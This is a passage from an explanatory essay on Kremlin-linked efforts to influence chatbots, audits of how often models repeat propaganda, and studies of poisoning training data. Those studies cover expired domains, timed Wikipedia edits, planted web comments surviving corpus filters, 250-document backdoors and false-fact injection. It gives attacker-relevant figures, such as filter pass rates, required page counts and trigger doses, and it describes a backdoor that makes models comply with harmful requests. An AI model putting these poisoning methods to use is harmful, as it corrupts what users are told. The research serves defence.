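Demos's evidence that the foundation built its pages for AI is weaker than its evidence about the chatbots' answers. Miller reports that 98 percent of the pages his team checked let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile review on the blog flyingpenguin, says that a common WordPress plugin adds this setting automatically and that the same code appears on Demos's own page announcing the report. If so, the setting isn't evidence of intent. The review also says that Demos never separated what the models looked up from what they learned in training. That criticism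 seems too harsh, because the answers cited the foundation's material through 437 different links, but a link doesn't show that the answer would have been different without the linked page.

The Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that studies disinformation and how it makes money, deliberately tested chatbots on data voids. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), it built questions from stories that Kremlin-aligned sites had promoted and mainstream outlets had barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent of its answers and Mistral in 71 percent. When they repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true 28 percent of the time and Mistral 48 percent.

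One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It had not, so there were no independent reports of a capture. Claude answered that the Russian Defense Ministry had claimed the capture, but that it could find only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation. Asked eight times, Mistral variously said there was no evidence, repeated the claim with a warning, repeated it with only an attribution, and stated it as fact. A screenshot of one answer would therefore not show how Mistral usually responds.

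GDI also found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. Audits that count links, including the one by Alyukov and colleagues, can therefore miss pages that a chatbot used.

### How the same behaviour becomes 5 percent or 71 percent

Under GDI's categories, Claude's careful answer about Volnoye counts as repeating the claim. That is defensible if the worry is that every mention by a chatbot spreads a claim to more people. However, most readers would doubt the Russian ministry after reading Claude's answer and believe it after reading Mistral's worst one.

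The same answers can produce different rates under different counting rules. If you count only claims that the model presented as true, GDI's 70 percent for Claude falls to about 20 percent of all 128 answers, and its 71 percent for Mistral falls to about 34 percent. Demos's 16.6 percent rises to 47.5 percent if you add the answers without a warning about the source.

| Audit | Where the questions came from | What counted | Rate |
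|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, ten of them narrow | Supported the falsehood | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | The same prompts | Linked to a Pravda site | 8% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims by a sanctioned Russian group | Endorsed the claim or treated it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Data voids | Presented the claim as true | About 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |
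| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 state-backed falsehoods, no malign prompts | Anything short of a clear refutation | About 25% |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, a third of the prompts malign | Repeated the claim, even with a caveat | 33% |
| Demos, July 2026 | The same 50 claims | As above, or gave no warning about the source | 47.5% |
| GDI, October 2026 | The same data voids | Repeated the claim, even to doubt it | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |

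The choice of questions matters about as much. ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five languages and found that almost a fifth of the answers cited sources it attributes to the Russian state. The rate was just over 10 percent for neutral questions and about 25 percent for malicious ones, according to Odessa Journal. The malicious questions were meant to elicit propaganda.

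None of these rates is the one that an ordinary user meets. In simplified form, that rate is

share of answers that are false = Σ over q of [ share of users' questions that are of type q ] × [ chance of a false answer to q ].

An audit estimates how often a chatbot repeats a falsehood, but only for a few types of question that the auditors picked because they expected trouble. Only the companies know how often people ask such questions. Suppose one question in 10,000 fell into a data void like Volnoye, and the chatbot stated the falsehood as fact 34 percent of the time, as Mistral did. Then about one answer in 30,000 would contain such a claim. The one in 10,000 is made up, and the true share could be a hundred times larger or smaller. Alyukov and colleagues ask the companies to publish aggregate data on what people ask, which would show how common these questions are.

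The nearest thing to an estimate of how often chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda comes from two Princeton researchers, Greene and Shapiro (2026), who criticise earlier audits for using small, opaque sets of questions. For *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, they wrote software that generates questions from both documented Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. The software put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports that when a question concerned a narrative the Kremlin was pushing, fewer than 10 percent of the answers agreed with it. The rate was lower still for ordinary questions. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

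This is much better evidence about normal use than any of the audits above, because there are many more questions and nobody picked them one by one. But the questions come from software, not users. An average over thousands of questions is also weak evidence about the obscure ones, where GDI found the trouble. The two results are compatible, because a chatbot can handle questions about the war well in general and still fail on Volnoye.

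NPR also checked the same falsehoods on four search engines, which people might use instead of chatbots. The chatbots challenged the falsehoods more often than the first page of ordinary results did. The AI summaries above the results on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo did worse than the ordinary results overall, though Google's summaries refuted most of the falsehoods. Google complained that the queries were "rare" and unlike normal use. That is true, and it applies equally to the queries in the tests where chatbots did well.

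### The case for grooming

People who believe that grooming works can argue that it only has to succeed on topics that few other sources cover, even if it can't outweigh Western journalism as a whole. Many copies of a story on sites that look unrelated can pass for corroboration, both to a search engine and to a model that reads the results. Translation changes the wording and may get copies past filters that remove duplicates. The operators can also keep registering new domains, so a company that blocks them has to keep updating its list.

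A lack of citations also doesn't rule out the network's influence, since claims learned in training come without any. The Common Crawl archive contains Pravda pages, as a later section describes. In Alyukov and colleagues' data, 17 of the 21 false answers had no Pravda link. Some of those 17 could have come from training text, although nothing in the audit shows that they did.

There is good evidence that state propaganda can shape a model through training. A paper in Nature, which Hendrix (2026) discusses in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, examined how state control of the media affects what models write, mainly in China. According to NPR, models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when the researchers asked in Chinese than in English, and the pattern extends to other countries with little press freedom. Pravda, however,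 does not control most of the news in English the way the Chinese government controls most of the news published in China. It may come closer to that level of control in a small language where a few outlets do most of the reporting, which is one reason to take its dozens of translations seriously.

### The case for data voids

Alyukov and colleagues think the chatbots produced these results because they searched for stories that only disreputable sites had covered. A user sees a falsehood only when the question is very specific, the subject is poorly covered, and the chatbot's safeguards fail. This combination is rare in normal use, and it would happen even without a campaign aimed at AI.

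Links to the network appeared only for narrow prompts, which fits this explanation well. If the network had groomed chatbots more generally, the links should have appeared for all kinds of prompts. The models are also unlikely to have invented the false answers, because several chatbots gave the same one to the same prompt, and none made up web addresses, which models often do when they lack information.

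Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich who has audited many of the same chatbots, told NPR he had found similar results, with AI tools giving more inaccurate answers when questionable sources abound and reliable ones are scarce. The news industry causes some of that scarcity. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Washington think tank FDD, points out that leading newspapers in democracies usually charge for access or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey are free to read. So a subject may be a void for a chatbot even though a subscriber to a good newspaper could read plenty about it.

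If this is right, exposing the network does less good than publishing more reliable reporting, and alarm about it may do harm, because Russian propagandists can cite Western reports of their success when they ask for more money.

### Voids that somebody makes

But a void can be deliberate. GDI describes voids as blind spots that "adversaries can create and exploit". The simplest way to create one is to invent an event, such as Anna Holt's bribe. For the first hours or days, the inventor's account is the only one available.

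A recent example comes from the US midterm elections. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online that accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video was fake, probably AI-generated and linked to Russia, and that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods. Talarico was one of the most heavily covered candidates in the country, but the misconduct was invented, which created an information void around it when it could do the most damage.

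Alyukov and colleagues concede that campaigns can target voids, but doubt that Pravda does, because its operators copy everything, including stories that Western outlets cover thoroughly. Someone exploiting voids would concentrate on obscure subjects. This is a fair argument about intent but a weaker one about effect, since an operation that copies every story into dozens of languages will fill many voids without aiming at any of them. It might even be the easiest way to fill them, because nobody has to guess which questions people will ask.

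Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "grooming". ASP and NewsGuard use the word for publishing in bulk to influence chatbots, which would naturally succeed first in data voids. Alyukov and colleagues use it mainly for planted text getting into training data and changing answers generally. There is little sign of this in the audits so far, but it is hard to detect by testing live chatbots with web search.

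### What would tell them apart

The disagreement is about whether the volume of articles matters. If a data void, meaning a lack of reliable sources on a topic, is enough by itself, one article on a Russian state site would mislead a chatbot about as well as a thousand copies of it, and the Pravda network would add almost nothing to the effect of the propaganda it copies. Researchers could test this in several ways.

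| Test | If bulk publishing works | If a void is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Compare false claims that have equally little honest coverage but different numbers of copies | Chatbots repeat the widely copied claims more often | The number of copies makes little difference |
| Take the network's sites out of the search results and leave the state media it copies | False answers become rarer | Chatbots find the originals and answer as before |
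| Switch web search off, and compare versions of a model trained before and after the copies appeared | The newer version prefers the false claim more often | Both versions do about equally well |
| Publish one accurate report on the subject | The falsehood often survives, because copies outnumber the report | The falsehood mostly disappears |

There is a little evidence for some of these. Thomas Germain's hot dog ranking fooled Google and ChatGPT with only one page, which supports the void explanation. But a rival's later page failed to displace him after blogs and the BBC had repeated his claim, which supports the volume explanation. In an informal retest published in November by UTS (2025), a university in Sydney, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested, including the one about Truth Social, and linked to fact-checkers. By then those claims were no longer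 in a void. GDI tried something close to the second test by excluding a list of sites from Claude's searches, but the list covered more than Pravda. A later section discusses GDI's test.

Only the third of the four tests checks directly for the network's text in the weights, and outsiders can't run it properly. They can switch off web search and compare two versions of a model, but they don't know which Pravda pages, if any, went into either, and the newer version differs in many other ways. ISD likewise says it has too little access to data to assess whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

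## False text in website comments that reaches training data

Nobody outside the AI companies can check whether the Pravda network's pages went into a commercial model. But the steps that turn a web crawl into training data are partly public, so researchers can run planted text through them and measure how much remains. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) did this with readers' comments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Comment sections let strangers put text on someone else's page, so a campaign can use them without first building 150 websites.

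Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted text to test whether it changed the models' answers. This matters as much as the counting, because a false claim can appear in a corpus of trillions of words without affecting any answer.

### Expired domains and timed edits

Research on data poisoning used to assume that an attacker could get material into a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do it in practice.

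Some training sets, mostly of captioned pictures, are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. If a domain lapses, anyone can buy it and serve something else. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million pictures. They bought some lapsed domains, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. To simulate an attack, they replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the targeted picture 60 percent of the time.

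False text can also enter training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and the snapshot software copies articles in a predictable order. A false edit made shortly before an article is copied stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer later removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a well-timed campaign could get edits into 6.5 percent of English articles. Most of the other languages they checked were more vulnerable, with the highest estimate at 25.3 percent. They made no edits themselves, and the estimate doesn't account for bans or limits on how fast one person can edit.

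Both weaknesses have fairly simple fixes. The publishers of six datasets now supply digital fingerprints of the original pictures, so a downloader can reject any picture that has changed. This check also rejects some good data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one older set, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched exactly. Wikipedia could wait a day before finalizing a snapshot and apply late corrections to it. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack and found none. They had no comparable fix for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare against and no editors to spot a bad page.

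Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, assumed that false text had already entered the training data and studied its effect. They replaced 0.001 percent of the tokens in The Pile, a public training corpus, with medical misinformation. Even this small amount significantly raised the risk of medical harm from the trained models' answers, according to a summary by NYU Langone, the New York hospital system.

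One token in 100,000 can be a large part of what a corpus contains about one drug. The supplement by Alber and colleagues shows that the names of specific medicines are among the rarest medical terms in The Pile, while depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most frequent. It also shows that most of the medical material comes from PubMed's journal articles and abstracts, where a stranger can't simply post text. So the study left open whether anyone could get that much false text in from the open web. Its proposed defence, a program that checks a model's medical statements against a database of established relations, would not help much with planted news, because no such database covers news claims, such as whether a mayor took bribes.

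### From a comment to a corpus

Graf and colleagues call their method HalfLife. It multiplies the chances that a planted comment gets through each step on the way to a training corpus:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering).

The researchers estimated the first factor from 181,857 pages in a late-2025 release of Common Crawl. To estimate the other two, they took saved copies of web pages, replaced real comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the software used to build Dolma 3, an open training corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. They posted nothing on live websites.

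| Step | Share that gets through | Left from 1,000,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment is still there after software reduces the page to plain text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the test for English | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

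The three filters together let through 5.5 percent, and the whole chain lets through about 0.13 percent. An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues chose 250 because an earlier study, described below, found that this many documents can plant a backdoor.

The filters keep or discard whole pages, so whether a comment gets in depends mostly on the article above it. Pages with real comments survived the filters 7.2 percent of the time, only slightly more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had got through, but survival did not significantly improve. A page with a test comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia easily passed the quality filter, which scores how a page reads and has no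 information about whether it is true.

An attacker would have less work to do than the figure of 190,000 pages suggests. Nearly all of those attempts fail because the page has no comment section, and an attacker who targeted only pages with one would need to post about 6,300 comments. The language filter also removes many pages that someone writing in English would never have chosen.

In other respects the figure is too low. Graf and colleagues counted every page with a comment section, but in a larger count only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages, or 23 percent, let people post without an account. If those are the only usable ones, an attacker would have to search about 820,000 pages to find enough places to post, which is still within Graf and colleagues' range of 100,000 to a million. Spam filters and moderators would remove some of the comments before a crawler collected them, and researchers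 can't measure how many without posting on live sites.

A bigger problem is that 250 comments contain far less text than the 250 documents in the earlier study. The comments total about 9,400 words, or perhaps 12,500 tokens, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000. Planting that many tokens would take about 8,400 surviving comments, which means trying to post on more than six million pages. If the attack depends on the amount of text rather than the number of documents, it takes some thirty times more work than the 250-comment figure suggests.

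Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13 percent with Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is only 0.067 percent. Their figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that somebody comments on every page in the archive that accepts comments. The comparison is still relevant to where developers look for trouble, since thousands of people watch Wikipedia for bad edits and there may be nobody watching the comment section of an old travel blog.

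### Why advertisements fail and rewriting doesn't help much

Advertising seems to be a less effective route into training data than comments, even though anyone with a budget can place text on thousands of sites at once. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no advertiser's text in any of them. The website sends out the page without the ad. A script on the page then runs an auction while the page loads in the reader's browser, and the winner's ad fills the slot. Common Crawl's crawler saves the page without running its scripts, so the slot stays empty.

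Some other crawlers do run the scripts. When Graf and colleagues visited 10,000 pages this way, most of the ad slots filled, but three quarters of the ads were in a separate frame whose contents the surrounding page cannot read. About 6 percent of the slots contained readable text, all of it either Google's automatic topic links or stray program code. The study left out sponsored articles, which publishers approve and place themselves. A crawler would presumably save their text like any other.

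Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test whether this removes planted material, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company or product was better than another remained in 65.3 percent of the documents, compared with 6.7 percent for the trigger phrase of another attack and 1.2 percent for strings of random characters, which can train a model to produce gibberish.

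A false belief can survive paraphrasing because it is carried by the meaning of the text, which a good paraphrase keeps. A backdoor depends on an exact string, which paraphrasing changes. Adding paraphrasing to the chain lowers the end-to-end chance from 0.13 to about 0.09 percent and raises the number of pages needed for 250 documents from 190,000 to around 290,000. That increase would hardly stop an attacker who could manage 190,000. Paraphrasing might even help the attacker by rewriting a grumpy comment about a mayor in the style of an encyclopedia.

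Treating comments separately from the rest of the page would be more effective. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments before filtering, filter them separately, or compare two crawls of the same page and distrust any text strangers added between the two. Website owners can require an account to comment or limit how fast people post. The publishing software WordPress is used on 85 percent of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings could have a wide effect.

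### What the planted text did to small models

Graf and colleagues measured the effect on models using three pairs of rival companies: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short texts that praised the first company over the second for reasons such as safety or cost. They trained models on 40 of these and kept 20 for testing. They then compared the probability a model gave each test text with the probability it gave the same text with the company names swapped. A model with no bias toward either company should give the attacker's unswapped version the higher probability about half the time.

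The researchers pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights from scratch, on about 40 tokens of web text per weight. Planted text made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent of the tokens. They then instruction-tuned each model on clean examples and tested it again.

The table shows how far the planted text moved the models' preferences, compared with unpoisoned models of the same size. The rows are ordered by the number of planted tokens, which can be estimated from the size of the training set and the poison rate.

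| Planted tokens (approx.) | Model size | Share of tokens | Shift in base model | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65M | 0.001% | +3.0 points | +1.8 |
| 260,000 | 65M | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 280,000 | 709M | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3B | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65M | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709M | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
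| 5.2 million | 1.3B | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 28 million | 709M | 0.1% | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 52 million | 1.3B | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

In the base models, the shift follows the number of planted tokens much more closely than their share. The 65-million model with 260,000 planted tokens and the 709-million model with 280,000 moved by similar amounts, although the share was ten times smaller in the larger model. Beyond two or three million planted tokens, the effect levels off at a little under 20 points. Graf and colleagues do not compare their results this way, and model size varies along with everything else, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds, a bigger corpus protects a base model less than one would expect.

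Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. Before tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the attacker's company in 71.5 percent of the comparisons. After tuning, it did so in 54.0 percent, compared with 51.3 percent for the clean model. With 20 test texts for each pair of companies, that difference is hard to distinguish from no effect.

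These figures come from planted texts laid out as a chat between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Graf and colleagues also tried a version without labels, which is the most like a real comment. At the highest dose, it moved the 1.3-billion-parameter base model by 18.2 points, but after tuning, the model was 0.3 points below the clean model.

The trend suggests that the problem might disappear in commercial models, which are far larger than 1.3 billion weights. But it rests on one tuning recipe and five model sizes, and the two largest models don't differ in a consistent direction. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), found a consistent bias toward the planted side even after post-training, so the two studies' results differ on how much survives. Graf and colleagues also didn't test whether the preference was gone or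 only hidden, a distinction that a later section on removal covers.

The experiment also differs from planted news in that it tested a matter of opinion, whether Citroen makes a more comfortable car than Renault, rather than a factual claim like the Holt bribe. The models never had to answer in their own words, a test that the attack through user votes in *LLM Hypnosis* had mostly failed. The 52 million planted tokens were made from 40 short texts, so each text appeared about 26,000 times. A real campaign would vary its wording, and this study doesn't show whether that would make it stronger or weaker.

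### The 250-document result

The number 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier studies had described how much poisoned text an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. If that percentage were fixed, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

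Researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, including 13 billion weights, where the planted text made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

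Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that switches a model from English to German, and with one that makes an assistant comply with harmful requests. For the harmful-request trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A larger model is trained on more clean text, but it also learns more from each example, and the two effects seem to roughly cancel out.

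The result is solid, but it does not show that 250 fake articles can change the factual claims a model makes, and Souly and colleagues do not say that it does. They studied a narrow set of backdoors, say that more complex behaviour may need more data, and did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training. In their language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

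The main difference between planting a false claim and planting a backdoor is that accurate pages contradict a false claim about a well-known subject, while nothing contradicts a backdoor's trigger phrase. A larger corpus contains more of those accurate pages, so the number of clean documents can determine whether a model learns the false claim, even if it can be irrelevant to a backdoor.

The experiments by Graf and colleagues offer a rough check. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to reliably turn models to gibberish held 420,000 tokens. Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model received slightly more planted text at the lowest dose, about 520,000 tokens. Its preference moved from 52.5 to 63.7 percent, and after instruction tuning it was 2.3 points above the clean model's. The shift was small, and it was on a question that has no settled answer on the honest web.

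### False statements against true ones

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, came closer to testing false text against competing true text. They continued training existing models on short sentences about capitals, including 465 true sentences for each country. For eleven countries, they added false sentences, such as ones saying that the capital of France is Berlin. With 500 false sentences per country, two small models still gave the true capital a higher probability in 15 of 33 cases. With 1,000, both models gave the false capital a higher probability in every case.

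When the models were trained on 500 false sentences and 465 true ones, neither version clearly won, but when the number of false sentences was doubled, the false version did. The new sentences also competed with whatever the models had already learned about France. But false sentences made up a very large share of the training tokens, about 21 percent in the first case and 35 percent in the second, and the models went through all of the training data three times. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, also found that the ratio of false to true items matters a great deal, as the next section explains.

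Tian and Rizoiu then tried real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires. They had taken legal action against 183 people in total, but that included people who got a caution. Tian and Rizoiu continued training a model with 1.5 billion weights on a small body of text that included 100 passages based on the posts, and asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires.

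Fifteen of the model's 36 answers asserted that people had been arrested for arson. The count was one after training on neutral text and three after training on corrected versions of the posts. Most of the prompts hadn't mentioned arson. Only seven of the fifteen answers gave the original figure of 183 arrests, so a search for that number would have missed more than half of them. Others gave figures of 13 or 133.

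That is far fewer than 250 documents, and the model repeated the falsehood in free text, which is a stricter test than comparing two probabilities. But the 100 passages came at the very end of training, in a batch of only 256,000 tokens, so about one token in 57 was false. This made the news easier to plant than in ordinary pretraining, where the same passages would be scattered among billions or trillions of tokens and the model would have much else to learn afterwards. The result therefore applies more to a company that updates a small model on a narrow set of fresh web pages than to one that trains a new model from scratch.

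A model may favour true statements because they fit together and false ones often don't, but this advantage can disappear when the false statements are consistent with each other. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave 59 percent of the probability to the correct solution, compared with the 50 percent expected from copying the frequencies in the data. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8 percent.

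The finding concerns mathematics rather than news, and the models were tiny. It is still a bad sign for planted stories, because a campaign that repeats one version of an event is consistent by design. It may also mean that honest confusion does less damage than a coordinated lie, since people who misremember what Anna Holt did will make different errors, which will partly cancel out.

Researchers who plant false facts in their own models sometimes use far more than 250 documents. To build their comparison models, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, generated 10,000 documents for each false fact and fine-tuned an eight-billion-weight model on them. The documents included news articles and textbook passages, and some stated the fact outright while others only assumed it. Their use of 10,000 documents doesn't show that a model needs that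 many to believe a false fact, and 250 isn't a threshold for belief either.

None of these experiments shows how many documents it would take to plant a false news story in a model trained from scratch. The number probably depends on how much accurate text on the same subject is in the training data, so small languages are more exposed. In Uyghur, state media alone makes up as much as 17.8 percent of web data, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of state media in training data.

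Researchers have tested related cases, but not one like the Holt bribe, an invented event in the life of a well-covered person. To test this directly, they could pretrain otherwise identical models with 10, 100 and 1,000 articles about such an event in the training data, put the models through normal post-training, and ask each one both "Tell me about Anna Holt" and "Did Anna Holt take a bribe?" Each run would take hours with models of the size that Graf and colleagues used. They report about nine hours for their largest model, on four machines.

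## Models retrained on a stream of true and false claims

A chatbot that a company updates with new text may already give, for example, Paris as the capital of France, so a false claim about the capital has to displace a true one. Two experiments tested how easily this happens. In one, researchers trained models on fixed mixtures of true and false passages. In the other, they had a model select which claims to learn from, then added checks to keep out false ones.

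### Puck or ball

For *Layer of Truth*, Churina and colleagues collected well-established facts and paired each with a believable wrong answer. For the fact that hockey players hit a puck, the wrong answer was a ball. The researchers produced both versions in several styles, including encyclopedia entries, news reports and forum posts. One of the false news reports is about a street hockey tournament where players are asked to bring a rubber ball. People do play street hockey with a ball, so a filter would have no basis for removing the report.

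They then continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on passages about 52 of these facts. The false version appeared in 10, 50, 90 or 100 percent of the passages, depending on the run. Each run took about 12,000 steps of four passages, or roughly 900 passages per fact.

Churina and colleagues define a model's belief as a comparison of two probabilities:

belief = log p(true answer | question; θ) − log p(false answer | question; θ).

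A positive number means the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one. Suppose a model gives the true answer, "puck", a probability of 20 percent and the false answer, "ball", 5 percent. The difference of the natural logarithms is about 1.4. If retraining changes the probabilities to 4 and 12 percent, the difference falls to about −1.1 and the belief has flipped to the false answer. The researchers also had the models answer in their own words and sorted the answers into correct, false and unclear.

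When a tenth of the passages were false, 5 to 9 percent of the models' answers were false. That rose to 27 to 33 percent when half the passages were false, and to over 55 percent for every model when nine tenths or more were. (The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for everything from half upwards, but the detailed results don't support that.) Unclear answers mostly stayed between 25 and 35 percent. As the share of false passages grew, the models gave confident false answers in place of confident true ones, so a developer who watched for hedging or refusals would have noticed nothing.

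The models may simply have been copying the frequencies in their latest training text. At 10 percent poisoning, the three-billion-weight model gave 8 percent false answers, 64 percent correct and 28 percent unclear. Of the clear answers, 11 percent were false, close to the share of false claims in the training passages. If so, what the model had read about hockey in its original pretraining did little to prevent false answers about the puck.

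The training text contained only passages about the test facts, so a poison rate of 10 percent means that 10 percent of the text about hockey pucks and 51 other things was poisoned, not 10 percent of the web. A real update would mix such passages with far more text on other subjects.

### Sudden flips and quiet benchmarks

A model's preference tended to stay level for a long stretch of training and then flip abruptly. When all the passages were false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 steps, or at most a million tokens. A developer who tests a model partway through an update could therefore find the old fact intact shortly before the model loses it.

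*Layer of Truth* also tracks the model's preference between the true and false answers from layer to layer. When at least half the passages were false, the switch to the false answer was concentrated in the last dozen of the three-billion-weight model's 36 layers. Asked about the fastest animal, a poisoned model still favoured "cheetah" over "tiger" until about layer 28. This suggests that the old fact was still somewhere in the weights, which matters for repairing the model (see the section on removal).

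When asked to justify their false answers, the models at first gave fluent explanations. One said that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons, when in fact it has two. After much more training, the explanations stopped making sense, but the false answers remained. A model that gave Marseille as the capital of France justified it with a tourist's post asking which neighbourhoods to stay in. By that point the narrow training had damaged the model generally, and the later results should be read with that in mind.

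Standard tests were a poor guide to these effects. Average scores on a test of truthfulness and a test of harmless, helpful behaviour changed by less than two percentage points. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, did fall sharply, from 53 percent to between 37 and 41 percent for the three-billion-weight model. Churina and colleagues attribute this drop to the false passages. But the same model lost at least as much, 15 to 17 points, after training on true passages only, so the more likely cause is prolonged training on text about 52 facts.

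Tian and Rizoiu tested a nine-billion-weight model on a broad knowledge exam. Its accuracy fell 4.4 points after training on false claims about capital cities and 4.1 points after training on true ones. A company that saw such a drop would have no reason to suspect poisoning, because an honest update lowers accuracy by nearly as much.

### Learning whatever is surprising

Churina and colleagues' models learned from everything they were given. A model that keeps learning from its users would have to be choosier, and one candidate for choosing is surprise: the average negative log-probability of a claim's words,

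s(claim) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(word | earlier words; θ),

where n is the number of words, or more exactly tokens. The less a model expects a claim, the higher its surprise.

Researchers have used this quantity for opposite purposes. *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (2020) proposed using it to detect false claims about COVID-19, on the theory that a model given truthful evidence will assign low probability to false claims. *SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) used it to choose which examples to repeat in training. It stores the most surprising examples from each training task and mixes them into later training, since the examples a model predicts worst are probably the ones it will forget first.

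A learner that seeks out surprise has a problem if lies are as surprising as the most useful lessons. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) measured the size of this problem in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*. They invented 120 people, gave each a birthplace, a profession, a language, an instrument and a sport, and streamed 400 of these facts to a model with 1.5 billion weights. They mixed in wrong facts about the invented people and false versions of real facts that the model already had right. At a poison rate of 30 percent, the stream contained 171 lies and 400 true new facts. They froze the original weights and trained only a small set of added ones.

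A model that trained only on surprising claims absorbed 99 to 100 percent of the lies about real facts at every poison rate, meaning that it afterwards preferred the lie to the truth. It also absorbed 68 to 86 percent of the lies about invented people, for whom it had no earlier facts to unlearn.

Selecting claims at random was not much safer. In the same runs, with the same number of claims per chunk, a model trained on randomly selected claims learned 88.9 percent of the lies about real facts, compared with 99.5 percent for the model whose claims were selected by surprise. Lies made up about a quarter of the training text for both. Selection by surprise therefore reliably selects lies that contradict facts the model has already learned, a few of which random selection misses, but it doesn't favor lies in general.

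The surprise learner stated 98 percent of the lies about real facts when it answered freely in the original wording. When the questions were paraphrased, none of the systems tested gave the false answer more than 37 percent of the time. *SuRe* uses surprise to choose which old examples to repeat, while the surprise learner, a harsher version of that method, uses it to choose which new claims to accept. No large chatbot is publicly known to choose what it learns this way.

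Surprise also predicts how far a new fact spills into other answers. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge* (2025) describes a model that learned a single text featuring the colour vermilion and then applied the word to human skin, polluted water and sand. The less probable a keyword was before training, the more it appeared where it didn't belong. Odd answers on other topics may therefore expose a very implausible lie, but they wouldn't expose a believable story about a mayor's bribe.

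### Asking a judge

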